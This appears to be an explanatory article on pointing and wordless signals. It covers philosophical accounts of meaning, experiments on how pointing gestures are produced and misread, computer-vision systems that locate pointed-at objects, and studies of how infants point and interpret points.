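# Pointing and gesture between cooperating agents: how wordless signals convey intent and how they are understood

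## What is a wordless signal, and what does understanding one involve?

Pointing is a gesture that indicates a direction, usually with an extended arm and index finger, so that someone else will attend to what lies that way. People also communicate without words by looking, nodding, miming, holding things up, and moving in ways they want others to notice. They do this when they share no language, when a room is too loud for speech, and often because gesturing is quicker than speaking. The agent (a person, an animal or a machine) that makes the signal is the signaller, and the agent that interprets it is the receiver.

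A customer in a bar catches the waiter's eye and points at her empty glass, and he brings her another beer. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy et al., 2021) lists this among the everyday uses of pointing, along with children showing adults where a lost object is. The waiter has to do at least four things. He has to notice that she is communicating with him and not just stretching her arm. He has to find the referent, which is the object, place or feature that the signal directs attention to. Here it is the glass, not the candle behind it. He has to infer what she wants, since she might want the glass refilled, taken away, or replaced because the rim is chipped. Then he has to decide what to do, which depends on more than her wishes. The bar may have closed, for example.

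He can fail at any of these and succeed at the others, and they do not happen in a fixed order. If her finger wavers between the glass and a saucer, the waiter will probably settle on the glass because he can think of something she would want done about it. His guess about her purpose then helps him find the referent.

The waiter relies mostly on information that is not in the customer's gesture. He served her the first beer, she knows that he did, and each knows that the other remembers it. This is part of their common ground, which is what two agents both know and know that they share. A waiter who has just come on shift lacks it and would have to ask what she was drinking. The waiter and customer are in joint attention when both look at the glass and each is aware that the other is looking. Two people who happen to stare at the same glass from opposite ends of the room lack this mutual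 awareness. To infer what she wants from her pointing, the waiter also needs theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do.

### Signals, cues and ostension

Suppose that she never pointed. She drained the glass because she was thirsty, and the waiter noticed as he passed. Her drinking was a cue, which is behaviour that informs an observer but was not produced for that purpose. A signal is behaviour that an agent produces in order to affect what another agent believes or does. The entry on signals in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with an injured deer. A wolf can see from the deer's limp that it will be easy prey, which does not benefit the deer.

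Biologists usually define signals by evolutionary history instead of purpose. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) adapts a scheme from earlier work in which a behaviour is a signal if it evolved to affect receivers and their response evolved to be affected by it. If only the response evolved in that way, the behaviour is a cue, and if only the behaviour did, it is coercion, such as a shove. With this scheme, nobody needs to decide what a monkey has in mind. It fits human gesture less well, because people improvise signals that didn't evolve, such as pointing at a beer glass, and a definition by purpose handles these better. On either definition, a cue can turn into a signal. In Smit's example, dogs' bared teeth at first just preceded a bite and later evolved into a threat. Something similar can happen over an evening in a bar, when a customer notices that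 the waiter responds to empty glasses and starts sliding hers to the edge of the table.

*Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) uses a similar case to argue that the customer who slides her glass is not communicating in the same way as the one who points. Someone who quietly leaves an empty glass where another person will see it intends to affect his thoughts, so she has produced a signal, but she gives him no evidence of that intention. She does give him that evidence if she touches his arm and points at the glass, waves it at him, or sets it down ostentatiously. Wilson and Sperber call such behaviour ostensive, meaning that it makes plain that she is trying to communicate. Ostension also changes what the receiver can conclude. If he merely notices the glass, he can infer that she might like a drink, but if she waves it at him, he can normally infer that she would like one.

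### Meaning as an intention that the receiver recognises

The idea that openness matters comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins with two uses of the verb "mean". A patient's spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted and it is not. Grice called the bell's kind of meaning "nonnatural" and tried to define it, mostly by proposing definitions and looking for counterexamples.

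Grice first proposed that a person means something by an act if she intends it to produce a belief in an audience. But she might leave a man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect him, and she wouldn't have told the detective anything. Her plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise her intention. So Grice added that she must also intend the audience to recognise her intention.

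Grice thought that this was still too weak. A child who feels faint may openly let its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help, but Grice wanted to call this letting someone know, as distinct from telling. He illustrated the difference with a photograph and a drawing. If someone shows Mr. X a photograph of his wife behaving too familiarly with Mr. Y, Mr. X will become suspicious whatever he thinks of that person's motives, just as he would if he had found the photograph by accident. If the person draws the same scene, Mr. X will infer something about his wife only if he thinks the person is informing him and not doodling. On Grice's final account, the receiver's recognition of the signaller's intention has to help produce the intended effect, and the signaller has to intend that it should.

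The account also applies to signals meant to prompt actions rather than beliefs. Grice imagined getting rid of a miserly visitor by throwing a pound note out of the window, which works even if the visitor doesn't understand the purpose. Pointing to the door, by contrast, works because he does understand it. Similarly, a policeman can stop a car by standing in front of it or by waving, but only the wave counts as meaning something.

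The customer's pointing passes the test as a request. The waiter can see for himself that the glass is empty, much as Mr. X can see what is in the photograph. But the waiter learns that she is asking for something only by recognising what she intends, and he goes to the bar because he recognises it.

Other pointing gestures pass this test less easily. A woman sees smoke coming from a roof, grabs a passer-by and points. He looks up and believes that the house is on fire, as he would no matter why she had pointed. By the standard applied to the photograph, she did not mean that there was a fire, which is odd to say about a warning. Reminders raise a different problem. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, someone holds up a rose to remind a friend that a woman's name is Rose. The friend already believes this and has only failed to recall it,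 so the signaller cannot be trying to give him the belief.

Wilson and Sperber kept Grice's central idea and simplified the structure. In their account, an ostensive signaller has an informative intention, which is to inform the receiver of something, and a communicative intention, which is to inform him that she has that informative intention. Unlike Grice, they do not require that recognising the intention help bring about the belief, so the woman who points at the smoke is communicating in the full sense. Sperber and Wilson (2015) later argued in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* that this account covers a much wider range of communicative acts than Grice had considered. The wider definition seems better for gesture, because so much gesture works by showing people things they can check for themselves.

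The split also separates understanding from believing. A receiver understands once he recognises the informative intention, but whether he believes what the signaller conveys depends on how far he trusts her. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two cases. In one, a person hunting for his keys sees a friend point to the toaster, where he left them. In the other, he sees a thief's accomplice point to the toaster while the thief pockets the keys. He understands both points equally well, but would be wise to believe only his friend's. With a request, complying takes the place of believing, so the waiter can understand the request perfectly and still not fulfil it because the bar has closed.

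The waiter still has to get from "she wants to tell me something" to "she wants another beer". Wilson and Sperber argue that anyone who openly demands attention encourages the receiver to presume that the signal will be worth the effort of interpreting it. The fact that her glass is empty would hardly be worth calling him over for by itself, so he looks for a conclusion that would be. They propose that receivers try interpretations in order of how easily they come to mind and stop at the first one that meets this expectation. They deliberately described relevance only in terms of rough comparisons, but Jiang and colleagues later gave it a numerical form.

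### Kinds of gesture, and reasons to point

Pointing directs attention to something, and the receiver has to look at the surroundings to learn what. An iconic gesture works by resemblance, as when a customer mimes drinking by tipping an imaginary glass towards her mouth. She can do this with no glass in sight. In *An Interactive View on the Development of Deictic Pointing in Infancy*, Rohlfing, Grimminger and Lüke (2017) describe the basic contrast this way: iconic gestures evoke absent referents, while points draw attention to present ones. They add that even one-year-olds sometimes point to refer to things no longer there.

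A conventional gesture, such as a thumbs-up or a nod, means what it does because people in a community expect one another to use it that way. Someone who has never learned the convention cannot work out the meaning from the gesture alone. Pointing is partly conventional too. In some places people point with the lips or the chin, and a visitor may miss it.

A signaller can also communicate without convention or resemblance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Sperber and Wilson's example of someone who, when asked how she is feeling, pulls a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. People understand her answer even though the gesture has no agreed meaning. Silence after a question can work the same way if the silent person makes it obvious that she is withholding an answer.

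Ordinary actions also inform people, though they aren't gestures. Grice mentions a man who puts on a tail coat, which leads onlookers to conclude that he is going to a dance, and a man with a cigarette in his mouth who reaches into his pocket, presumably for matches. Both men are just going about their business, and the observer infers the purpose from the action. Researchers disagree about where gesture begins. Rohlfing and colleagues include a three-month-old's change of posture as an adult comes to pick it up, which Grice's definition would exclude. They count the movement whether or not the baby intends to communicate, because it contributes to what the two are doing together.

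People also point for different reasons. Rohlfing and colleagues distinguish four motives, which developmental psychologists have studied mainly in infants.

| Motive | Technical name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To request an object or action | Imperative | The customer points at her glass so that the waiter will refill it |
| To give someone information he needs | Declarative informative | The waiter is looking for his pen, and she points to it on the floor |
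| To share an attitude | Declarative expressive | She points out a dog asleep under the next table, hoping that her friend will be charmed too |
| To ask for information | Interrogative | She points at an unfamiliar bottle with her eyebrows raised |

The arm and finger can look identical in all four cases. The receiver tells the cases apart by the signaller's face, what each of them already knows, and what they were doing beforehand. A waiter who mistook an expressive point at a dog for an imperative one would think the signaller wanted the dog brought to her.

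### Wittgenstein's piece of paper

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) opens with a passage in which Augustine remembers learning to speak as a child. Augustine says he worked out which things his elders' words named by watching their faces, eyes and movements, which he describes as a sort of natural language common to all peoples. Wittgenstein objects that this treats the child like a visitor to a foreign country who already has a language, just not the local one.

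In a later passage on pointing, which appears with Lois Shawver's commentary in *Aphorism 31-38 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. He then asks what the reader did differently each time.

For Wittgenstein, whether someone points to an object's shape or its colour depends on the circumstances, on what happened before and after. People naturally say that they concentrated on one or the other, and he grants that they often do something distinctive. To attend to the shape, for example, they may trace the outline with a finger or screw up their eyes so that the colour blurs. But they don't always do so, and a learner who watches his teacher's eyes travel round a circle can still take the word "circle" to mean something else. Similarly, in Wittgenstein's chess example, holding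 up a piece and announcing "This is the king" explains the piece's use only to someone who already knows roughly how the game goes.

A point is therefore sparse. It supplies a direction and very little else, with no verb, no tense and no way to say "not". In Jiang and colleagues' terms, it is also overloaded and indirect. An overloaded signal has many possible meanings, and context determines which one is meant, as with the paper. A signal is indirect when its referent differs from its message, as when the customer points at a glass but means a beer. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with two hunters in a forest. The younger one sees a broken stick and thinks nothing of it. When the older one points to the same stick, the younger one realises that their prey has passed that way. He has seen nothing new, but he now knows that an experienced companion thinks the stick worth his attention.

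Wittgenstein and Grice seem to disagree about what gives a gesture its meaning, but their accounts of how a receiver understands it are similar. Grice explains meaning by the signaller's intention, while Wittgenstein denies that any inner act of "meaning the colour" makes a gesture a point at the colour. Yet Grice said he did not want to fill conversation with complicated mental events, and that we judge what someone intends largely from general usage and from what would fit her evident purposes. If a man shouts "pump" at a fire, for example, we assume he wants a pump for fighting the fire, not a bicycle pump. A waiter interpreting a gesture needs the same sort of evidence, whichever philosopher is right about what meaning consists in.

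Wilson and Sperber contrast two models of communication. In the code model, the receiver looks up each signal in a shared code. In the inferential model, the receiver treats the signal as evidence of what the signaller intends. A shared code might be enough to interpret a thumbs-up, but it isn't enough for pointing, because the same outstretched arm can be a request for a wrench, a warning about a cable or a reach for a shelf. The distinction also matters for machines that work with people, such as a robot that fetches tools in a workshop. When the robot makes a mistake, an engineer needs to know which part of the task went wrong. Better cameras may help if the robot misjudged the direction of the arm, but not if it found the right wrench and didn't understand that the mechanic wanted it put away.

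## How does a pointing finger pick out its target?

When a mechanic points at a wrench, a robot with excellent cameras can still look in the wrong place if it follows the wrong line. A signaller usually points at something out of reach by raising her hand until her fingertip meets the target in her own view, which puts her eye, fingertip and target on one line. Her arm slopes in a different direction because her shoulder is lower than her eye. A receiver who watches from the side tends to follow the line of her arm and looks too high.

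*Spatial (Mis-)Interpretation of Pointing Gestures to Distal Referents* (Herbort and Kunde, 2015) measured both sides of this mismatch in 64 students. In one task, the students pointed at numbered squares on a vertical pole while sensors tracked their arms and eyes. The line from eye to fingertip predicted the target's height almost perfectly (an average R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect), while the line from shoulder to fingertip was a much weaker predictor (0.55).

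In the other task, the same students looked at computer-generated pictures of a man pointing at a pole 1, 2 or 3 m away, and clicked where they thought he was pointing. The ranking reversed, with a model based on the arm line reaching 0.91 and one based on the eye line reaching 0.40. Tilting the man's arm by 10 degrees moved the guesses by 16 cm at 1 m and 35 cm at 3 m, while tilting his head by the same amount moved them by less than 1 cm.

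The head mattered surprisingly little, given that people usually look at what they point at. The head and arm often pointed in different directions in the pictures, but that doesn't seem to explain why the students ignored the head, since a second group who saw natural combinations of the two gave nearly the same answers. So did a third group, who saw an arm with no man attached. A fourth group had no trouble telling where the man was looking when asked. These follow-up groups had only six people each, though their answers were very consistent.

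### A worked example

Suppose the signaller's eyes are 1.6 m above the floor and her shoulder is directly below them, at 1.4 m. She points at a light switch 1.0 m above the floor on a wall 3 m away, and her fingertip is 0.7 m in front of her.

The line from her eye to the switch drops 0.6 m over 3 m, so it drops 0.14 m over the first 0.7 m, which puts her fingertip at 1.46 m. That is 6 cm higher than her shoulder, so her arm slopes slightly upwards even though the switch is well below it. If the receiver extends the line of her arm, the line rises another 6 cm for every 0.7 m and reaches the wall at 1.66 m, so he looks 0.66 m above the switch.

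In general, the error is:

error = (eye height − shoulder height) × (distance to target ÷ forward reach − 1)

With these numbers, that is 0.2 × (3/0.7 − 1) = 0.66 m. The formula doesn't include the target's height, so she would mislead him by the same amount if she pointed at the ceiling. The error is zero at her fingertip, where the two lines cross, and grows with distance to about 9 cm at 1 m and 37 cm at 2 m.

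Real observers don't extend the line quite straight. The farther away the pole was, the more the students' guesses drifted towards the height of the pointer's shoulder. Herbort and Kunde modelled a guess as a weighted average of two heights, the one that the arm line gives and the one where the observer would expect a target before seeing any gesture, which they set at shoulder height:

guess = (1 − k) × arm-line height + k × shoulder height, where k = w ÷ (w + (1 − w)/d²)

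Here d is the distance in metres and w is a number fitted to each person. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a reasoner relies more on prior expectations when the evidence is less reliable, and an extended line gets less reliable with distance. On average, k was about 0.06 at 1 m and 0.35 at 3 m. The arm line alone explained 67% of the variation in the guesses, and adding the pull towards shoulder height raised this to 91%. Herbort and Kunde chose shoulder height partly because it matched the average of all the guesses, so a general pull towards the middle of the range would produce much the same results. However, they report a control experiment that supports their choice.

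For the light switch, the pull lowers the receiver's guess from 1.66 m to about 1.57 m and reduces the error to 0.57 m. But for a power socket at 0.5 m, the arm line reaches the wall at 1.16 m, below the shoulder, so the pull raises the guess to 1.24 m and increases the error to 0.74 m.

### Live pairs, and whether instructions help

When one person pointed live and another watched from 2 m to the side, the observers' guesses were too high at every distance. Herbort and Kunde (2016), in *How to point and to interpret pointing gestures?*, repeated this with 36 new pairs. Among pairs who received no special advice, almost none of whom mentioned using an eye-line strategy, the error averaged about 21 cm over distances of 1, 2 and 3 m. The simple formula overestimates this error, giving 37 cm for the same distances. The pull towards shoulder height explains part of the difference. Pointers also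 sometimes hold the finger a little below the eye line, and not everyone has the proportions of the signaller in the example.

Herbort and Kunde then tried to correct this error by telling one group of observers to ignore the arm and follow the line from the pointer's eye through the fingertip, with a diagram to show how. This removed only about a quarter of the error, when it should have removed all of it. Some observers may not have followed the advice. Seven of the twelve mentioned the eye line when asked afterwards how they had done the task, and their errors averaged 12 cm, against 21 cm for the other five. Even these seven guessed too high, which suggests that an outstretched arm is hard to ignore.

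Changing how people pointed also helped somewhat. Errors fell at 2 and 3 m when pointers rested their head on their shoulder, which brings the two lines closer together. In a second experiment with 18 pairs, pointing with closed eyes cut the error by nearly half, which makes sense if pointers normally steer the fingertip by sight. Imagining a stick that extended the arm to the target made no reliable difference. It is easier to follow the earlier paper's advice to point a little lower than feels natural and to assume that other people mean something lower than they seem to.

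Oddly, adults haven't learned this after a lifetime of pointing. Pointing 150 times just beforehand did not change how the students read the pictures, and people who pointed in a particular way did not tend to read points in the same way. Herbort and Kunde suspect that people rarely get useful feedback. Usually words or an obvious target make up for the error, and when a point fails, people move closer, describe the thing, or blame each other.

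The mismatch comes mainly from where people stand. In *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*, Herbort, Krause and Kunde (2020) had 24 women control a virtual pointer's arm or judge where she was pointing. They did each task both through her eyes and from 3.5 m to her right. Through her eyes, their pointing and judgements closely followed the line from eye to finger. From the side, both shifted towards the line of the arm, at least for height, and the women controlling the arm held it lower.

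A receiver can therefore do better by moving his eyes close to the signaller's, but looking over her shoulder may not be close enough. In the 2015 study, that view lowered the guesses by only about 3 cm. *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space* (Krause and Herbort, 2024) describes observers as combining the direction of the arm with what they see behind the fingertip, and giving the latter more weight the closer they are to the pointer's position. The study also found that swinging the arm left or right changed how high people thought it was pointing. A formula that treats height separately, like the one above, misses this effect.

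### Pointing as touching from a distance

Herbort and Kunde compare the fingertip to a cursor that the signaller moves over the scene in front of her. In *The origin of pointing*, O'Madagain, Kachel and Strickland (2019) propose that pointing grew out of touching. Cosmos' *Pointing originates from touch* reports that babies as young as six months touch things with a pointing hand, and do so less as they begin to point. On this account, a baby notices that its parents look at whatever it touches, learns to direct their attention that way, and then starts "touching" things that are too far away.

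Their evidence comes from games with infants, older children and adults. *What's the point?* (O'Madagain, 2021), a summary for TheScienceBreaker, explains how they drew two lines on video stills of people pointing. One extended the finger like an arrow, and the other ran from the eye through the fingertip. The line from the eye predicted the target better. People who pointed at a surface set at an odd angle also turned their wrists to match, as if to touch it. When children of 18 months and 3 years interpreted a point, they mostly chose the object that the pointer seemed about to touch. Older children and adults were more flexible.

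The touching and cursor explanations both predict the eye line, so it doesn't favour either one. The wrist angles are better evidence for touching, since a cursor works equally well at any angle. Still, comparing age groups can show that points resemble touches without showing that pointing develops from touching, and babies might explore less with their fingers at that age for some other reason. Both explanations could also be true, since pointing could have begun as touching and still depend, in adults, on lining things up by eye.

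### What machines gain from the right line

In a computer-vision task called embodied reference understanding, a system gets a photograph of someone pointing and a sentence about the target, and must draw a box around the target. In *Understanding Embodied Reference with Touch-Line Transformer*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a neural network that predicts both the box and the line from eye to fingertip, which they call the virtual touch line. During training, the network is penalized if the object it chooses lies off that line. They also trained a version that used the line from elbow to wrist.

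The eye line fails when the signaller looks at the robot or the camera instead of at the target. *AD-DINO* (2024) describes a girl who points accurately at a nearby lipstick while her eyes are well off the line through the lipstick and her fingertip. It uses a line that adapts to the target's distance. Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues (2025) instead trained two networks in *CAPE*. One receives a map with a bright band running from the head through the fingertip, and the other receives a map whose band starts at the wrist. A further step chooses between their answers, partly with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

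The scores below are out of 100 and all come from the same test photographs, a collection called YouRefIt. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) exceeds the stated level.

| System | Overlap 0.25 | Overlap 0.50 | Overlap 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original YouRefIt model | 54.7 | 40.5 | 14.0 |
| Touch-Line, elbow to wrist | 69.5 | 60.7 | 35.5 |
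| Touch-Line, eye to fingertip | 71.1 | 63.5 | 39.0 |
| CAPE | 75.0 | 65.4 | 35.7 |

Switching from the arm's line to the eye line gained between 1.6 and 3.5 points, so most of the improvement over the original model must have come from the rest of the network. At the loosest level, CAPE's head-line network scored 72.9 alone and its wrist-line network 69.6. Taking whichever answer had the higher confidence gave 73.4, only half a point more than the better network. The rest of CAPE's gain came from its full selection rule, which also compares each candidate with the sentence. At the strictest level, CAPE falls behind Touch-Line, and Eyiokur and colleagues attribute this partly to CAPE's much shorter training.

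These scores are also weaker evidence about wordless pointing than they seem. Grounding DINO, a general detector that searches for whatever the sentence describes and makes no special use of the gesture, scored 57.9 at the loosest level. Work since CAPE includes *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2026).

Another way to allow for error is to replace the line with a cone that widens from the fingertip and give each object a probability that decreases as its angle from the centre increases. Herbort and Krause, in *Do pointers' choices of finger-referent distances reflect their representations of pointing accuracy?*, describe a hypothesis that people represent their own accuracy this way. A cone allows for an unsteady hand, but it doesn't correct for choosing the wrong line. In the worked example, the light switch is 16 degrees below the arm line, measured from the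 fingertip. A cone centred on the arm line and reaching 15 degrees to each side would miss the switch, while a much narrower cone centred on the eye line would include it.

Wide cones also take in more objects. When Eyiokur and colleagues replaced the narrow band in their head-line network with cones of 15 and 30 degrees, the score at the loosest level fell from 72.9 to 70.0 and 71.5 respectively, which they attribute to clutter in ordinary scenes. Their system also sometimes picks an object that is on the line but at the wrong depth, because a flat photograph doesn't show how far away things are.

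A robot that points for people has the reverse problem. Herbort and Kunde suggest designing its gestures around how people interpret them, even if the gestures look unnatural.

### Pointing without a finger

All of this assumes that the signaller points with her hand. In *The Preference for Pointing With the Hand Is Not Universal*, Cooperrider, Slotta and Núñez (2018) gave a communication task to American undergraduates and to Yupno speakers in Papua New Guinea. The two groups pointed about equally often, but their preferred ways of pointing differed starkly, and the Yupno used the head and nose. In nose-pointing, which Cooperrider and Núñez (2012) described from video recordings, the signaller scrunches up her face and moves her head towards the target.

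A detector that looks only for an extended finger will miss these signals, as it will miss pointing with the lips. Worse, it may mistake a hand resting on a table for a pointing gesture and report a target with high confidence. Measuring the eye–fingertip line more accurately won't help, because these signals don't involve a fingertip. A designer who learned from the Würzburg experiments that observers hardly use the head might even ignore the head, though it is the only part of the body that shows the direction in these cases.

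Head tracking would give a rough direction, but people often turn their heads without pointing at anything. The scrunched face probably helps a Yupno receiver tell a point from a glance, so a detector would need to recognise it too. The expression may also carry its own meaning. Yupno speakers switch between nose-pointing and finger-pointing, which Cooperrider and Núñez take as a sign that the two are not interchangeable. A system that reduces both to a line through the room would lose the difference.

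## What do infants understand about pointing and requests for help?

Most babies begin to point between 9 and 12 months of age, when they can say almost nothing. A one-year-old who points at a biscuit tin clearly wants something to happen, but developmental psychologists disagree about how much the child understands. Michael Tomasello and his colleagues have defended a rich reading, in which infants point to influence what an adult attends to or knows, and expect people to use such signals to help one another. On leaner readings, infants may have learned only that an outstretched finger makes adults pay attention to them or hand things over. Another proposal is that infants point to get information, which requires some idea of what adults know but no wish to help them.

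An infant who has only learned that pointing works will point to ask for food in much the same way as one who understands why it works. Experimenters have therefore looked for situations in which the two would behave differently, usually by changing what the adult needs or knows while keeping the objects the same.

### Pointing for an adult who is searching

Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2006), in *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others*, tested whether infants would point when they had nothing to gain from it. They studied 25 twelve-month-olds and 28 eighteen-month-olds, all of whom already pointed, according to their parents. An experimenter used an object such as a pen or a hairclip and then dropped it, apparently by accident. She looked around in surprise and, if the infant hadn't pointed after about five seconds, asked where it was. On other trials she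 dropped a toy that she and the infant had been playing with. About nine in ten infants of each age pointed to a dropped object at least once, and infants pointed on 58% of trials overall. Only about 5% of the points came with signs that the infant wanted the object, such as reaching or whining, and all of those points were at toys.

The infants might have been remarking on the noise of the falling pen or answering the experimenter's question, so Liszkowski and colleagues ran a second experiment with 32 new infants, half of each age. This time the experimenter did a small job that required a tool, such as punching holes in paper to put it in a binder, while another object lay unused on the table. Then she lost track of both objects. Sometimes she knocked them to the floor or put them away absent-mindedly, and sometimes a second experimenter moved them while she was out. On some trials nothing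 moved, but she had used up her supplies and the infant could see more behind a barrier that blocked her view. She searched for about 15 seconds before asking where the object was.

The twelve-month-olds pointed to the object the adult needed on 24% of trials and to the other object on 9%. For the eighteen-month-olds, the figures were 35% and 10%. Four-fifths of all points came before the adult asked anything. Infants who want an object for themselves usually keep pointing or reaching once an adult has it, but these infants did so on only 14% of the trials with points. When Liszkowski and colleagues excluded those trials and the points that looked like reaches, the infants still pointed more often to the needed object.

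The unused object is an important control because it shows that the infants weren't pointing at just anything that had moved. But the experimenter had also picked up the needed object, named it and used it twice, which may have made it more interesting. Her searching might also have prompted pointing, because an adult who frowns and raises her palms draws attention. Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello (2008), in *Twelve-month-olds communicate helpfully and appropriately for knowledgeable and ignorant partners*, controlled for this by having the adult search in both conditions. Twelve-month-olds pointed more often to an object that she had not seen fall than to one whose location she knew.

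Meng and Hashiya (2014), in *Pointing Behavior in Infants Reflects the Communication Partner's Attentional and Knowledge States*, studied pointing when the adult wasn't searching for anything. Sixteen infants aged 13 to 18 months played with an experimenter and one object for a minute, and with their mother and a similar object for another minute while the experimenter was away. Both objects then appeared in windows behind the experimenter, who chatted to the infant but didn't ask what was there. When the infants pointed, 66% of the time they pointed first to the object that was new to her, compared with 50% expected by chance. Another group showed no preference when both objects were new to her.

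The infants may have been telling her about something she had missed, or asking to hear what she would say about the one object she hadn't yet discussed with them. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Infants sometimes prefer to point to what they have already shared with an adult rather than to what is new to the adult. In Liebal, Carpenter and Tomasello's *Infants' Use of Shared Experience in Declarative Pointing*, an adult and an infant got excited together about one type of thing. Eighteen-month-olds later pointed to a picture of that type more than to another picture, but only for the adult who had shared the excitement. Results at 14 months were mixed. Meng and Hashiya suggest that their own findings differed because of what the adult could see. Their experimenter had her back to the objects, while the adult in Liebal's study could see both pictures and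 didn't need to be told that they were there.

### Changing the gesture to suit what the adult knows

Counting how often infants point can't rule out another simple explanation, that they are just being persistent. Pet dogs and apes also repeat their signals until they get what they want. In *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs of Their Communicative Partner*, Tauzin, Call and Gergely (2024) therefore also examined the form of the gesture.

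Tauzin and colleagues tested 18-month-olds at a table with a desirable toy and a dull plastic cube in a line between infant and adult. The adult asked, "Where is it? Show it to me!" When the cube stood between the infant and the toy, an ordinary point would seem to indicate the cube. The infant could avoid this by raising an arm to point over the cube, or by moving the arm sideways and turning the wrist to point around it. The researchers called these gestures modified points.

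In the first experiment, with 24 infants and both objects in full view, infants modified 68% of their points when the toy was behind the cube and 9% when it was in front. A distant object on a table appears higher in the infant's view, so an infant who lines up a fingertip by eye might raise the hand even if no cube were in the way. To check this, Tauzin and colleagues put the toy in the far position with no cube in front of it. Infants modified only 24% of their points, so distance can't explain most of the effect.

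In two further experiments, each with 48 infants, both objects were hidden under identical cups. In one, the adult who asked for the toy had either hidden it herself or been out of the room when a colleague hid it. In the other, the colleague swapped the objects either while the adult watched or after she had left. If she had left, she returned with a false belief about where the toy was.

| What the adult knew | Modified points, toy behind | Modified points, toy in front |
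|---|---|---|
| She had hidden the toy | 24% | 25% |
| She had not seen the hiding | 37% | 13% |
| She had seen the swap | 20% | 18% |
| She had missed the swap | 54% | 13% |

Infants also pointed at the toy itself more often for an adult who didn't know where it was (70%, against 48% for one who did) and for one who had missed the swap (75% against 51%). These figures seem to overlap heavily with those in the table. An ordinary point appears to indicate the nearer cup, so an infant who makes ordinary points wherever the toy is will be right about half the time, which is roughly how often infants were right for adults who knew. Tauzin and colleagues argue that the infants saw no need to be precise because the adult already knew where the toy was.

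Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that 18-month-olds adjust their pointing to what the other person knows, which great apes did not do in an earlier version of the task. Each experiment has another possible explanation, but neither explanation covers both. In the first, the adult who hadn't seen the hiding was always a different person from the one who had just been at the table, and a change of person might make infants more attentive. In the swap experiment, the adult who knew left the room after the swap, so infants had to remember the new location a little longer before she asked.

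Tauzin and colleagues also claim that infants may distinguish a false belief from ignorance, because they pointed to the toy more often in the first case. This claim is much weaker because it comes from an exploratory comparison between separate groups of infants, with rates of 75% and 70% (p = 0.046).

### Understanding other people's points

Suppose an adult hides a toy in one of two boxes and then points to that box. The infant can't see the toy, and must work out that the adult is pointing to the box because the toy is inside. In *One-year-olds comprehend the communicative intentions behind gestures in a hiding game*, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) used this game with children aged 14, 18 and 24 months. Children of all three ages used the point to find the toy, but they did not treat a similar hand posture as a clue when the adult held it absent-mindedly, without addressing them.

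The experimenter's finger was extended in both conditions, so if infants merely searched wherever a finger drew their eyes, the absent-minded gesture should have helped them too. Eye contact may still have made them pay more attention to the whole scene. Graefenhain, Behne and colleagues made that explanation less likely in *One-year-olds' understanding of nonverbal gestures directed to a third person*, in which the experimenter addressed an assistant while the infant looked on. Infants of 14 and 18 months still used the point to find the toy, and they again did no better than chance when she extended her finger without communicating.

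Younger infants can also play the game. In Behne, Liszkowski and colleagues' *Twelve-month-olds' comprehension and production of pointing* (2012), twelve-month-olds mostly found the toy, and many pointed to the right place when it was the adult's turn to look. The infants who understood points were mostly the ones who produced them. One understanding of pointing may support both skills, but infants who are generally more advanced or more sociable might also do better at both.

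Infants can also interpret the same point differently depending on context. In Liebal, Behne and colleagues' *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures* (2009), two adults each did a different activity with the infant, and then one of them pointed to an object. Eighteen-month-olds responded with the activity they had shared with that adult, but 14-month-olds did not. The younger infants did use shared experience in a simpler version, in which they tidied up toys with an adult. They tended to put away a toy when that adult pointed to it, and were less likely to do so when the person pointing had not tidied with them.

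This looks like an early use of common ground, though association alone might explain it. If one adult always tidies up, seeing her may remind the infant of tidying, without the infant considering what they both know. Either way, the infants had to combine the gesture with a memory of the person who made it.

Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010), in *21-Month-olds understand the cooperative logic of requests*, tested a subtler inference. If a woman with a cup at her elbow asks someone to get her a cup, she presumably means a different one, since she could have picked up the nearby one herself. An adult asked 21-month-olds for an object when one candidate was right in front of her and another was across the room. When her hands were free, the children took her to mean the distant one. In the other condition, her hands were occupied, so she would have had difficulty fetching either. Cheshire's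 (2011) summary of the study reports that twice as many children fetched the distant object when the adult had a hand free.

A child who had learned that adults usually ask for distant things would have fetched the same object in both conditions. An explanation based only on learned rules would need another rule about people with their hands full to account for the difference. A simpler explanation is that the children considered what the adult could do for herself, though far from all of them did.

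### Helping without a signal, and against one

Infants can also recognise a need that nobody has communicated. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) showed 24 eighteen-month-olds an adult having trouble with various tasks. In one, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and reached for it without success. In the matching control, he threw the peg down on purpose and didn't reach for it. Twenty-two of the infants helped at least once, usually within ten seconds, before he had looked at them or mentioned the problem. They helped less in the controls.

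The reach was a cue and not a request, at least in those first ten seconds, so the infants must have worked out the man's goal from what he was doing. Pointing to a lost hole-puncher requires the same ability. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that infants may enjoy completing other people's actions without caring much about the people.

Older children sometimes help by refusing to do what they are asked. In *When Kids Know Better*, Martin and Olson (2013) had an adult ask three-year-olds for a particular cup to pour water into. When that cup was cracked, children often handed her an intact one instead. They tended to give her the cracked cup when she wanted it for a purpose the crack didn't affect. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* (Martin, Lin and Olson, 2016) found that children would also sometimes override a request when a person's wishes conflicted with her welfare.

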